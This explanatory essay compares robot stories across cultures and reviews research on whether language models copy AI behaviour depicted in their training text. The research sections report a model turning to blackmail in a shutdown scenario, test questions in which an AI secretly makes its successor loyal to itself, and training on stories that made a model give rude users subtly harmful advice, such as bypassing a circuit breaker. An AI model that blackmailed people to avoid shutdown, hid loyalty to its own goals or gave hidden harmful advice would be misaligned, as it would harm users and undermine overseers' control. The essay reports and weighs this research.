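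A nation's favourite fictional robot seems to be a poor guide to what its people think about robots. Writers often explain Japan's supposed love of robots by contrasting the Terminator with Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, a robot child who protects people and first appeared in the early 1950s. But a 2007 survey of several countries by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Japanese participants did not have a particularly positive attitude to robots, and that Americans were the least negative.

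In an old Chinese story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist text, an artificer named Yan Shi presents King Mu with an artificial man that walks, sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the furious king wants Yan Shi executed. Yan Shi takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint, and the king is delighted. Unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, Yan Shi completely understands his misbehaving creation and can dismantle it on the spot.

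The story of the runaway servant began outside English. Lucian told it in Greek and Goethe in German, and the word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920 in which artificial workers wipe out mankind. One of the best versions is in the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, where an inventor builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter N. His rival asks it for Nothing, and it starts removing things from the world one by one. He begs it to stop and it does, but it can't bring back most of what it removed, because those things begin with other letters.

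Someone would have to count to find out whether the plot is as common in, say, Yoruba or Tamil storytelling as in Hollywood, and American films have spread so widely that it might be too late to separate local stories from imported ones. Some critics think the larger problem is who gets to decide which story matters. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to ranking extinction as the most important risk when misinformation has already done damage in countries such as Kenya. This objection would hold even if every culture had its own version of the sorcerer's apprentice, because it is about whose suffering counts.

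### What models learn from stories

Researchers have begun to test whether language models pick up habits from the stories in their training text, a possibility that weakens Pinker's case against fearing AI. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text, including novels and essays about AIs that turn on people. Developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Some researchers suspect that a model told it is an AI assistant will act as AIs do in the text it learned from, in which case warnings about AI would help cause the behaviour they describe. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, who called the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real. He noticed that some misbehaviour in models closely resembles what people had predicted online.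 The models may have copied the predictions, or the predictions may have been accurate.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test, in which the researchers trained four small models from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text filtered to remove most passages about AI. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus about 1% of extra synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. These documents showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model more than 4,000 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

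| What the model learned from | Questions the extra documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most passages about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had little effect, and none on new questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so even the 51% need not show much tendency to behave badly. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to new questions. The filtered model is the best evidence that existing text does some harm, but the filter removed discussion of AI in general, so the result can't be attributed to fiction specifically.

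After later training, and with a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the one given good examples. But the model that had seen extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They trained each model only once, and the models were far too small to act as agents, so the results cover written choices, not actions.

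In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the idea on a model similar to its o4-mini. The researchers added about 230,000 of the same documents between pretraining and reasoning training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the good documents helped and the bad ones hurt, as expected, though less than before. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations, and on average there was none when the models worked as agents. On some tests, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good ones. The researchers had no good explanation, but they wondered whether any discussion of AI going wrong makes the problem more noticeable to the model.

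Two months later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave a more favourable account in *Teaching Claude Why*, which tries to explain why Claude 4 turned to blackmail in Anthropic's shutdown experiment. They think the model's safety training had covered mostly chat, so in this unfamiliar situation it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think it "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

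In one experiment, training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

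Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not take out the bad ones, so their result is good evidence that adding good stories helps, but weaker evidence that the bad ones caused the behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) made that hypothesis sound like a finding, though Anthropic had encouraged this. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as tracing the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

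The results from OpenAI and Anthropic conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning and deliberately left out safety. Anthropic's included tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which may have reinforced what the documents taught. Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasons and feelings. In a separate experiment with examples in chat form, Kutasov and colleagues found that showing a model the right action in situations like the test cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also included good reasoning cut it to about 3%.

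### One novel's worth of bad advice

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes the other side, arguing that later training usually removes such effects and that anything one group writes is "a drop in the ocean". The project has an interest in this conclusion because it writes scenarios of AI disaster, including *AI 2027*, from which Tice and colleagues took the question about the successor. But the arithmetic supports it. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens of documents to their models' pretraining. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so a novelist would have to write about 38,000 novels to match them.

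A much smaller amount can matter if it comes late in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave the finished model GPT-4.1 further training on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives good advice until somebody insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The model learned to do the same. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user was rude, and never when the user stayed polite. In one case, it told a user to bypass a kitchen circuit breaker. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave rude users harmful advice in less than 1% of conversations. Together, the 100 stories are about as long as one short novel, and they contain no robots or AIs.

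The model copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, polite and helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model mostly copied the habit of talking about bees. It also learned more from characters at famous universities than from otherwise identical ones at less famous places. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect, meaning that a model learns more from characters who resemble the assistant it already is.

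Nobody has shown that the effect also holds for published fiction. If it does, Mephistopheles may be a more worrying influence than the Terminator, because he is polite, learned and eager to help. The apprentice's broom should hardly matter because it has no character for a model to resemble. But these experiments placed the stories at the end of training, with nothing afterwards to correct their influence. Developers choose what goes into those final stages, so they are better placed to harm a model this way than people who write warnings.

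### Teaching the stories to people

Some advocates also want the people who build AI to learn from the old stories. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, interviewed the mythologist Josh Schrei for its podcast. Schrei, host of the podcast The Emerald, argues that tales such as Prometheus and the sorcerer's apprentice teach initiation, responsibility and care, and can guide technologists by reminding them what it means to be human. He also helped create a five-part course on the subject.

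Initiation is the least familiar part of Schrei's case, and the apprentice's story explains it well. Lucian's Eucrates eavesdropped on a spell that his teacher had kept from him. In a tradition with initiation, a teacher hands over dangerous knowledge in stages, and the pupil must show he can manage each stage before he gets the next. Surgeons and airline pilots still learn roughly this way. The proposal is strong because it describes a practice rather than an attitude. Under it, a new engineer could not start ten thousand agents in her first month. But no senior engineer has yet experienced what the newest models can do, so nobody can initiate the others.

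There is almost no evidence that the stories themselves make people responsible. The Center presents an argument and a course, but neither is a test of that claim. Surgeons and pilots learn caution from supervision, examinations and the study of accidents, without these stories. Musk told students the story of the man with the pentagram in 2014 and later founded an AI company. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons teach better than bare examples, which is encouraging for anyone who uses stories to explain why a rule exists, but they studied language models, not people.

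A company could cheaply test whether the apprentice's story changes how engineers behave. It could teach the story to one group of new engineers, give a second group a plain account of how OpenAI overlooked the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and give a third group neither. Some months later, it could run a drill to see which group is quickest to halt a suspicious test run. The third group is needed because the drill may teach more than either lesson.
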